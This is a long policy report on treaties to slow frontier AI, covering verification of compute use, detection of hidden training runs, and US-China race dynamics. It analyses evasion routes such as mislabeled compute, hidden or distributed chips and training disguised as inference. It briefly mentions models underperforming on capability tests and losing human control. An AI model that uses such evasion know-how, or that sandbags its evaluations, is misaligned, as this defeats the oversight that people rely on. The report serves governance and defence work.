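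Scher and colleagues also count four new nuclear states, but note that experts generally credit the treaty with keeping the number lower than it would have been. Four failures in more than fifty years is a respectable record for limiting nuclear weapons, but it would be disastrous for superintelligence if MIRI is right that one failure could kill everyone. The nuclear example is therefore more encouraging to someone who thinks AI accidents would be serious but survivable than it is to MIRI.

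The physical differences between nuclear technology and AI partly favour an AI treaty. Several countries have learned to enrich uranium, but only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. However, people can copy algorithms and model weights in minutes. The claim that security guarantees mattered more than the nuclear treaty also weakens the case for an AI treaty less than it seems to, because all three full designs rely on the power of the United States and China to bring in everyone else. But it does mean a treaty's text would achieve little if either country lost interest.

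### Lost benefits, surveillance and secrets

All three designs let people go on using existing models, so the main loss would be what stronger models might have achieved. This loss would be greatest under the MIRI treaty, which could last for decades and bans research as well as training. Its technical body could exempt medical technology and other safe uses, even from the 10²⁴ limit, but that would protect only specialised tools. MIRI's researchers also expect costs to industry and financial markets. These losses are easy to justify for anyone who puts the chance of extinction near 10%, but they are probably too high for someone who puts it at one in 100,000.

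The treaty would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres, training runs and researchers. Its designers admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence with almost no public oversight. That answer is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for decades before they needed the protection.

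The draft's voting rules are also a problem. A Chinese or American inspector, acting alone, could stop a university in the other's country from training a mid-sized model. Other countries would have to obey a council on which they might have no seat. The veto is probably necessary to get both powers to join, but the treaty needs to limit its use for commercial or political purposes, for example by setting a deadline for decisions and requiring written reasons.

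Inspectors might also steal what they see. Under the MIRI treaty, a developer has to show them all its code and training data, which may include medical records or trade secrets. They would work under supervision and could not take storage devices or data away from the site, but they could still remember ideas. The list of approved techniques reduces this danger, because a legal training run should contain no new methods worth stealing, but the data would still need protection. Plan A accepts the loss of secret algorithms from the start and tries to protect only the weights.

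The hardwired pause may reveal the least about what chip owners are doing once the old chips are gone. Inspectors have much less need to monitor how a chip is used if they know it physically cannot train a frontier model. This is one of the best arguments for changing the hardware, but it applies only after a transition in which inspectors would have to examine a great deal.

### Political will

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign their treaty. They hope leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control often has. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of the hardwired pause. He added that a cyberattack crippling critical infrastructure could quickly change what officials consider reasonable.

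The designs are still useful despite this admission, because leaders may have only weeks to act after a disaster and are more likely to choose well if someone has already worked out the details. But a treaty that has to wait for a disaster may arrive too late. MIRI's researchers say that governments must halt frontier training before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running. After that, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with much more intrusive inspections, and inference-only chips would offer no protection against a dangerous model that those chips could already run.

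They thought their draft, from November 2025, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. Since then, companies have built more data centres and trained models that do part of their research. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists other developments that could remove the option of a treaty, including training spread over many sites, new methods that need less hardware, and a way to make AI chips without giant factories. It rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. Governments that are not ready for a treaty could still slow some of these changes now, for instance by recording where new chips go while a few companies make nearly all of them.

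## How compliance would be checked

A company can break a limit on AI development by lying about how it uses chips that inspectors know about, or by using chips hidden from them. Auditors and evaluators working inside the company can catch the lies, while finding hidden chips takes registries, satellites, intelligence services and informants. A government that regulates its own companies mostly has to worry about lies, because it can search buildings and prosecute people. In an agreement between the United States and China, neither government would trust the other's assurances, and each would have to check for both lies and hidden chips.

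### Auditing declared chips

A cap on research compute is only as good as the accounts behind it. Larsen and Dean published theirs together with a bookkeeping procedure, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, the model and the data. One sample entry has a researcher running a training script on a web dataset for 96,000 chip-hours.
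2. AI models and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't.
3. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
4. It estimates how much compute stood idle, including spares, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.
5. It publishes the share that went to each purpose.
6. An independent auditor verifies the published figures.

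The conversion to H100-hours in step 3 can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company uses H100s for 600,000 hours to serve customers and a newer chip, which does 2.5 times as much work per hour, for 400,000 hours of research. Research takes 40% of the hours but 62.5% of the compute (1,000,000 of 1,600,000 H100-hours). If companies could report unconverted hours, they could make research's share look smaller by keeping their best chips for it.

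The auditor can first check whether the reported chip-hours add up. A company with a million chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its reported jobs and idle time account for only 680 million, the missing hours equal about 55,600 chips running all month. Purchase records show how many chips the company should have. Power readings show whether chips reported as idle were in use, because a busy chip draws several times as much electricity as an idle one.

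Falsely labeled compute is harder to catch than unreported compute. Larsen and Dean argue that their basic procedure could not verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, but this figure does not come from a trial. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% for capability research might be using 21%. The cap would still have most of its effect, since their example company starts at 64%.

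The same log would help enforce a waiting period. Each entry for internal work names the model that did it, so an auditor can search the capability research entries for any model that is too new.

Regulators also need a common rule for what compute to count. Casper (2025) warns that compute thresholds are practical only with clear accounting standards. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, for example, someone must decide whether the compute used to write it counts towards the smaller model's total. If it doesn't, a company can stay under a limit by moving compute from training into data generation.

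### Jobs that are hard to classify

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. For instance, training on people's ratings of a model's answers made models better at following instructions and much more useful to customers. Because such work counts towards Larsen and Dean's cap, some of the most practical alignment research would compete with other capped work for a small share of the chips.

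The purpose of a job may also become clear only later. One team may test a model for coding mistakes as a safety check, and another may use the results to train the model's successor. An auditor would have to track how the results were used after the job ended. Some business customers also require the company to keep no record of their conversations, so an auditor could not review them.

An agreement between states might require proof only that certain chips run existing models and do not train new ones. Reinforcement learning makes this hard to prove because it trains a model on its scored attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference. An inspector who saw only the attempts might think the chips were serving customers.

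Inspectors could make training impractical by slowing the links between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, a full set of corrections to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. In normal training, chips exchange corrections every few seconds. Developers can compress the corrections and send them less often, but there is little evidence of how well this works for a frontier model.

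Another method is to record what goes into and out of the racks, then rerun a random sample on a separate computer with the approved model. If the outputs differ, the chips were doing something else. If inspectors rerun one job in a thousand, a company that fakes 1,000 jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but one that fakes 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. But the inspectors' computer would hold the model's weights and users' requests, which the company wants to keep secret. Cryptographers can prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but for a large model the proof still takes vastly more computation than the original work.

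### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can ask why a researcher ran a job or what the company decided not to test, which an auditor can't learn from logs. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

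Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. At OpenAI, METR has so far carried out separate investigations. It examined the Hugging Face attack afterwards and later tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #192* that more work remained. An investigation can explain a failure, but an evaluator with an employee's access might have asked before July which training runs nobody was monitoring.

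Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US government agency, work inside the largest American banks. The banks pay for the agency through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss the examiners. The examiners can demand a bank's records, and the agency can order it to stop unsafe practices.

Anthropic's evaluators are in a weaker position because they work under a contract with the company. The company also keeps a "narrow" power to redact their findings, as Sinha notes in The New Indian Express. Some redaction is reasonable, because a public report on a security flaw could help attackers. But the evaluators should be able to send the full report to a regulator, and the company should not be able to end the contract because it dislikes the findings.

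A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require each frontier developer to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The auditor would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate and whether the company followed its own policy. The published draft did not force companies to obey the auditor, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. Licensing keeps out unqualified auditors, but if companies can choose among the licensed ones, a lenient auditor will attract more business. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors.

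Access and independence are not enough if nobody acts on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. An evaluator's report needs a deadline for the company's response and a regulator who can stop the work if the company misses it.

Embedded evaluators would do little to reassure a foreign government. The Chinese government would not rely on Americans chosen by American companies, and the US government would not let Chinese inspectors have the same access to OpenAI's research as its employees.

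### Searching for undeclared chips

Chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find later. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) says compute is suitable for verification partly because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have large amounts of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, identity checks on buyers and a record of every transfer. Plan A would also require government permission for resales, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

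The blog compares this with the way the United States tracks addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burdens factories and pharmacies but is far from a surveillance state. It adds that the Trump administration adopted some similar rules in January 2026, when it opened the way for certain chip sales to China. Chipmakers must check their customers, make sure those customers check their own customers, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Parts of a tracking system therefore already exist, although they serve trade policy.

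A chip can also help confirm its location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. The check fails if someone extracts the key, because a different device near the server could then send the signed reply.

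Inspectors who visit a data centre can test whether its register is accurate by checking a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of them are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling can show that chips have left a declared site, but it cannot find undeclared sites, so Scher and colleagues would also allow challenge inspections, in which one country asks to see a suspicious building in another.

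Governments would combine satellite images, electricity data, customs and financial records, and intercepted communications to work out where to look. A large data centre needs a substation or its own power plant, and its cooling equipment gives off heat that satellites can detect. But these signs show only that the building exists because, as Sinha points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

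People working on a secret project know what it is doing and may expose it. Suppose a project employs 500 people and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. With 50 people, it is about 40%. If AI takes over most of the research, a government could run a project with far fewer people, which would weaken this check. For people under tight surveillance, the yearly chance of speaking out may also be much lower than 1%. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

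Several unreliable methods can work well together. If four independent methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of detection. In the earlier example of a ten-year pause, that is high enough to deter cheating at the start, but far too low if superintelligence would bring lasting dominance. The methods are also not fully independent, since a government that hides buildings well probably screens its staff well too.

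### How big a hidden training run would be

This example uses a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about half of what GPT-6 Astra probably took. It assumes that the run lasts 100 days and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice.

- Total chip time: (5 × 10²⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds.
- Length of the run: 100 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
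- Chips needed: (1.25 × 10¹²) / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts Colossus, an xAI data centre, at 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the hidden run would need about 217 megawatts, as much as 180,000 American homes use on average. A government could hardly hide such a site from satellites for long, though it might pass the site off as an ordinary data centre or place it beside an aluminium smelter.

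The table shows what happens when the people running the project are patient, spread it out, or wait for better methods.

| Version of the run | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 145,000 | 217 MW |
| One site, a full year | 39,600 | 59 MW |
| 20 sites, 100 days | 7,200 | 11 MW |
| One site, 100 days, a tenth of the operations | 14,500 | 22 MW |
| One site, 100 days, after two years of threefold gains in methods | 16,100 | 24 MW |
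| Ten sites, a full year, after the same gains | 440 | 0.7 MW |

The last version needs only about as much power at each site as two or three supermarkets. Satellites and electricity data would be almost useless for detecting it, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants. Better hardware makes hiding even easier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every 13 months, so the electricity needed for a given run falls by about a quarter each year.

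The table assumes no loss of efficiency when a training run is spread across sites, so it understates how hard cheating would be. Slow links between sites waste chip time, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that someone using consumer devices instead would need 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model.

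The AI Futures Project is fairly optimistic about finding the chips. It estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's designers. The project expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for one that costs $10 billion. These costs are planning estimates for equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet, but even if they were several times too low, monitoring would cost little compared with what companies spend on chips.

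The remaining 1% could still matter. If the world had 20 million comparable chips, 1% would be 200,000, enough to complete the hidden run in 72 days. One project probably couldn't gather them all, because they would belong to many owners in many countries. If tracking reduced the share to 0.1%, those chips together would need about two years. Plan A relies on legal projects staying ahead of any secret one, but a complete halt would remove that protection.

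### Which methods are ready

Governments already use many of the tools for finding large buildings. The tools for proving what happens inside them are much less mature.

| Method | What it can show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data, intelligence, informants | That a large site exists | In use for other purposes |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site holds | Familiar from arms control, but needs an agreement |
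| Checks on chip buyers | Who received new chips | US rules cover some sales |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and tests its models | Anthropic has committed to them |
| Verified compute disclosure | How a company divides its compute | A published design |
| Reruns and memory wipes | Whether chips run only approved models | Early experiments |
| A complete monitoring system for a data centre | All large uses of its chips | A design |
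| Chips that enforce limits themselves | That a forbidden run cannot start | Mostly designs |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a field now developing pilot systems to prove claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference". One method is to wipe a rack's memory between jobs, which would stop it from building up the results of secret training. In an early test, however, Amodo's engineers took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and apparently still missed part of the storage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines such tools into a first general design, and its author wants critics to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tests it in a laboratory. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry build test sites and then one fully verifiable data centre.

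*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed special-purpose hardware. Harack, the report's corresponding author, thinks verification is much less likely to work for detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, which armies will not let rivals inspect.

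A pause need not wait the few years that new verification tools would take. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 LessWrong post by David (in Somerville), argues that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later let the data centres reopen. David says he is not an expert, but his reasoning is sound, because an inspector can confirm that a building has no power far more easily than that its chips are only answering questions. Without the new tools, governments would therefore have to give up useful AI services, which makes them less likely to sign.

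In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts supporters' claim that equipment could make Plan A "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right that verification cannot remove the need for trust, but it can reduce that need, which was enough for the Cold War treaties.

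### Why treaties limit what inspectors can count

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave the other side a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty signed that August covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Both countries later conducted hundreds of underground tests.

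The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) followed the same principle. Their first agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers. But satellite images did not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limit.

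A limit on chips could have a similar effect. Companies would put more effort into algorithms, which satellites cannot count, and would get more out of each permitted chip. According to Sinha, Amodei offers SALT as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Sinha objects that no one can count a rate of self-improvement from anywhere. That is literally true, but a treaty could limit something that contributes to the rate. The proposals differ greatly in how easy such limits would be to check.

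| Limit | What inspectors must establish | From outside | With access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making training chips | What a few factories produce | Partly | Yes |
| Size of a training run | Operations used on known chips | Only the site's maximum | Yes, once the tools work |
| Waiting period | Which model helped with which research | No | Mostly |
| Research compute cap | The purpose of each job | No | Approximately |
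| Capability ceiling | The true ability of the best internal model | No | Only if the company reveals its best model and the model does not underperform |
| Risk ceiling | The probability of a disaster | No | No; assessors can only estimate it |

By the standard of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, only the controls on chips and very large data centres are ready for a treaty between rivals. The waiting period and the research cap suit domestic law better, because a national regulator can demand logs and question staff. Checking compliance with capability and risk ceilings depends on expert judgement even when the company cooperates fully.

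More intrusive checks would widen the choice, but War on the Rocks argues that any extra assurance can also expose valuable secrets, and that limiting this exposure leaves doubts that opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more inspections. Better AI makes the problem worse because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and deduce secrets from the same data.

The article therefore considers a more modest agreement that would require the United States and China each to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was building. This would suit two countries that expect any lead to be temporary, but a country that expected a lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

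## If China or another country does not join

If American companies slowed down for a year and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would take the lead, and their government would gain the military and economic advantages of having the best AI. The dangers would be the same, but the most capable models would belong to developers who took no part in the slowdown and answer to an authoritarian state. If AI were doing most AI research by then, even a short lead could grow until nobody could close it. The slowdown would have made Americans less safe and deprived them of a year of benefits.

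This argument makes three assumptions that are open to doubt: that Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones, that they would progress as quickly without newer American models to learn from, and that China would race regardless of what the United States did.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. It relies mainly on Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

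China's estimated lag behind Claude Mythos depends on the starting date. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, the think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model of the same level by February 2027. That is a year after Anthropic began withholding Mythos and about eight months after it stopped.

Other estimates range from two months, in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, to eighteen months, which President Trump told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports two more, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

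| Reported by | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Society | Frontier models | 2–3 |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | Models with freely available weights against the frontier | 3–6 |
| Tom's Hardware (Epoch) | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |
| Council on Foreign Relations (US and UK governments) | Hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 | About 6 |
| ChinaTalk | Frontier models, including unreleased American ones | About 9 |
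| CBS News (Trump) | The countries' overall positions | 12–18 |

Trump's figure is the least reliable, because he gave no method and had just said that he would not slow down or share technology. The other figures measure different things, but most fall between three and nine months. Some Chinese executives are also cautious about China's prospects. In January Justin Lin, who headed Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in that time.

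### What China gains by following closely

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy, and calls this drafting. The best-known method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Followers can also read about techniques that already work, buy training data that has become cheaper, or steal secrets.

ChinaTalk uses work by the think tank IFP to estimate how much drafting helps Chinese developers. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates from evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments that distillation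 shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. Without drafting, Chinese developers would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

The remaining 6.5 months match the lag Epoch observed, which is reassuring. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and the gap might also be small because Chinese companies get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk questions this explanation because companies with more compute can run more experiments, and American companies can copy Chinese efficiency tricks too.

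If the estimate is roughly right, the objection needs to be qualified. Chinese companies could probably reach the same level within months if American companies stopped, but they would then have to make further progress without American advances to follow and with much less compute.

### Why limits on inputs and delayed releases differ

A limit on research compute slows frontier development in the United States, which reduces the American lead. The loss is smaller than it may seem, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. On IFP's figures, four doublings of the compute advantage (a factor of 16) are worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table applies this rate to a cut in American research compute.

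| American research compute | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Quartered | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The middle column is more plausible than the last because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. The lead would take time to shrink to the levels shown. These figures support ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on inputs would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Still, a cap as strict as Larsen and Dean's, roughly the bottom row, would leave little room for error.

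A delay in release works differently because American companies keep improving their models in private. ChinaTalk supposes that drafting saves Chinese developers about six months and that American companies hold each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then learn from models six months older than before. For simplicity, this report also assumes that American companies previously released models as soon as they finished them and that Chinese models were seven months behind.

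| Situation | Chinese lag behind the best private American model | Chinese lag behind the best released American model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hold | 7 months | 7 months |
| During the hold, if drafting doesn't matter | 7 months | 1 month |
| During the hold, if Chinese models keep trailing released ones | 13 months | 7 months |

Chinese developers would probably be 7 to 13 months behind the best private model, so the hold would preserve or even widen the American lead. The effect would build up gradually, since Chinese developers could keep learning from models that are already public. But the hold would not address fears about what a company's own models might do before release. The unreleased models would also be an attractive target for thieves, and a single successful theft could close the gap at once.

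### When racing is in a country's interest

Whether Beijing would race depends partly on what it thinks it could win or lose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. The researchers come mainly from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Five quantities determine the result:

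- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. It is zero if the countries are level.
- σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. The larger it is, the more the race depends on luck.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence. Both countries suffer it, whoever caused it.
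- *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − *s*)/σ).

In this example, two evenly matched countries have *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 5, so losing control is five times as bad as winning is good. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.50. If only A races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, giving it an 82% chance. Its expected value is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or 0.08. The other values are calculated the same way, with A's first in each cell.

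| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **A races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is the same assurance game that companies may face. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will pause. If *C* were 2, that threshold would rise to about 79%.

The model yields four situations. Both countries may pause, both may race, or each may want to pause but fear betrayal, as in the table above. In the fourth, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints. The next table shows which situation arises at different costs when the countries are level and when one leads by Δ = 0.2, enough to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice.

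| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Countries level | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Mutual fear of betrayal | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Mutual fear of betrayal | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 2, the follower races, as the objection predicts, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader knows this and still does better by pausing, because it probably wins anyway and avoids adding its own 15% risk.

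In the model, a pause can be in a country's interest, but whether it is now depends on the cost *C*, which nobody can measure and the two governments may disagree about. When one country is ahead, the leader pauses whatever the follower does if the leader estimates *C* at above about 1.4, but the follower pauses only if its own estimate is above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but their evidence is mostly American and British, such as open letters, polls and a 2023 order by President Biden. We can infer little from it about China's leaders, who seem to think rapid self-improvement is far off.

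The assumption that a pause removes all risk of losing control is also optimistic, since the AI Futures Project doubts that even a few years would be enough. The preprint assumes that the countries choose only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

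### Whether there is a race to win

The winner's advantage may be smaller than the example assumes. Asia Society argues that AI has no finish line at which one country becomes all-powerful, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched countries can both rationally pause once *C* is above 0.8, rather than 1.6.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contends that so far only the United States seems to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that by provoking China into one, it would risk losing the race, starting a war that might turn nuclear, or letting AI escape human control. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for human-level general AI. This fits a strategy that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI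 Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls "fast follow", in which China catches up in chips and relies on its manufacturing strength to apply AI.

However, some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Beijing could also change its goals quickly if American models began to give the United States a clear military advantage. China's present policy is a reason to try diplomacy, but it is weak evidence that China will stay behind.

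### Chips, copying and theft

A country that plans to slow down alone can first try to lengthen its lead. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have talented researchers but too little compute, and that they stay close behind through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls.

Export controls are meant to widen the gap in compute. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy, under licence, but Chinese companies have ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They have also rented chips in other Asian countries.

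A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). One source said the rule could push the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months apart if the company lost all its overseas computing.

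These are early reports from unnamed sources, but the effect could be large. By IFP's figures, halving Chinese compute would offset the lead lost by halving American research compute. Congress has also considered writing such controls into law. Of two bills introduced in 2025, the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

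Export controls could become less effective as China makes better chips. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. But Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more restrictions will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for seeing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

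Limits on copying would reduce how much American models help Chinese companies. Chan told VOA that these limits would have an earlier effect than chip controls, because distillation helps mainly in post-training, while large pretraining runs need the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people collecting it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this has cut the data distillers get by 90–99%. The success rate of testers hired by OpenAI to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

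These are the companies' own figures, and distillers can also buy access through resellers or train a model to reconstruct the missing reasoning. In programming, customers must be able to see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, so a rival can learn from both. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to an Alibaba campaign that focused on software engineering and long tasks. Moonshot denies that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

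Protecting the weights matters even more to a country that slows down. A rival that steals them gets the model itself, rather than the imperfect copy it could make through months of distillation. If the United States used a slowdown to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing, it might regain part of the lead it lost by slowing down.

### Why pressure can make a deal harder

Tighter controls help a country slow down alone, but they may also discourage the other country from joining. One reason comes from the KU Leuven model. If the leader's advantage grows from zero to 0.2, the cost must exceed 3.6 rather than 1.6 before the follower would join a pause, because racing is the follower's best chance of winning. A follower might therefore accept a pause when the countries are level but refuse one when it is far behind.

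The model leaves out bargaining. Washington could offer to ease the controls in return for a limit on training, but China would have to believe that the controls could end. The November rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). The Treasury Department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side in the AI talks.

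Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. Separate meetings make sense if the talks are about a hotline or shared safety tests, but they would not work for a treaty that limits frontier training, because each country's chip supply determines how much it would give up under the treaty.

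### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both and describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The White House fact sheet uses almost the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither account mentions a limit on training, and Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

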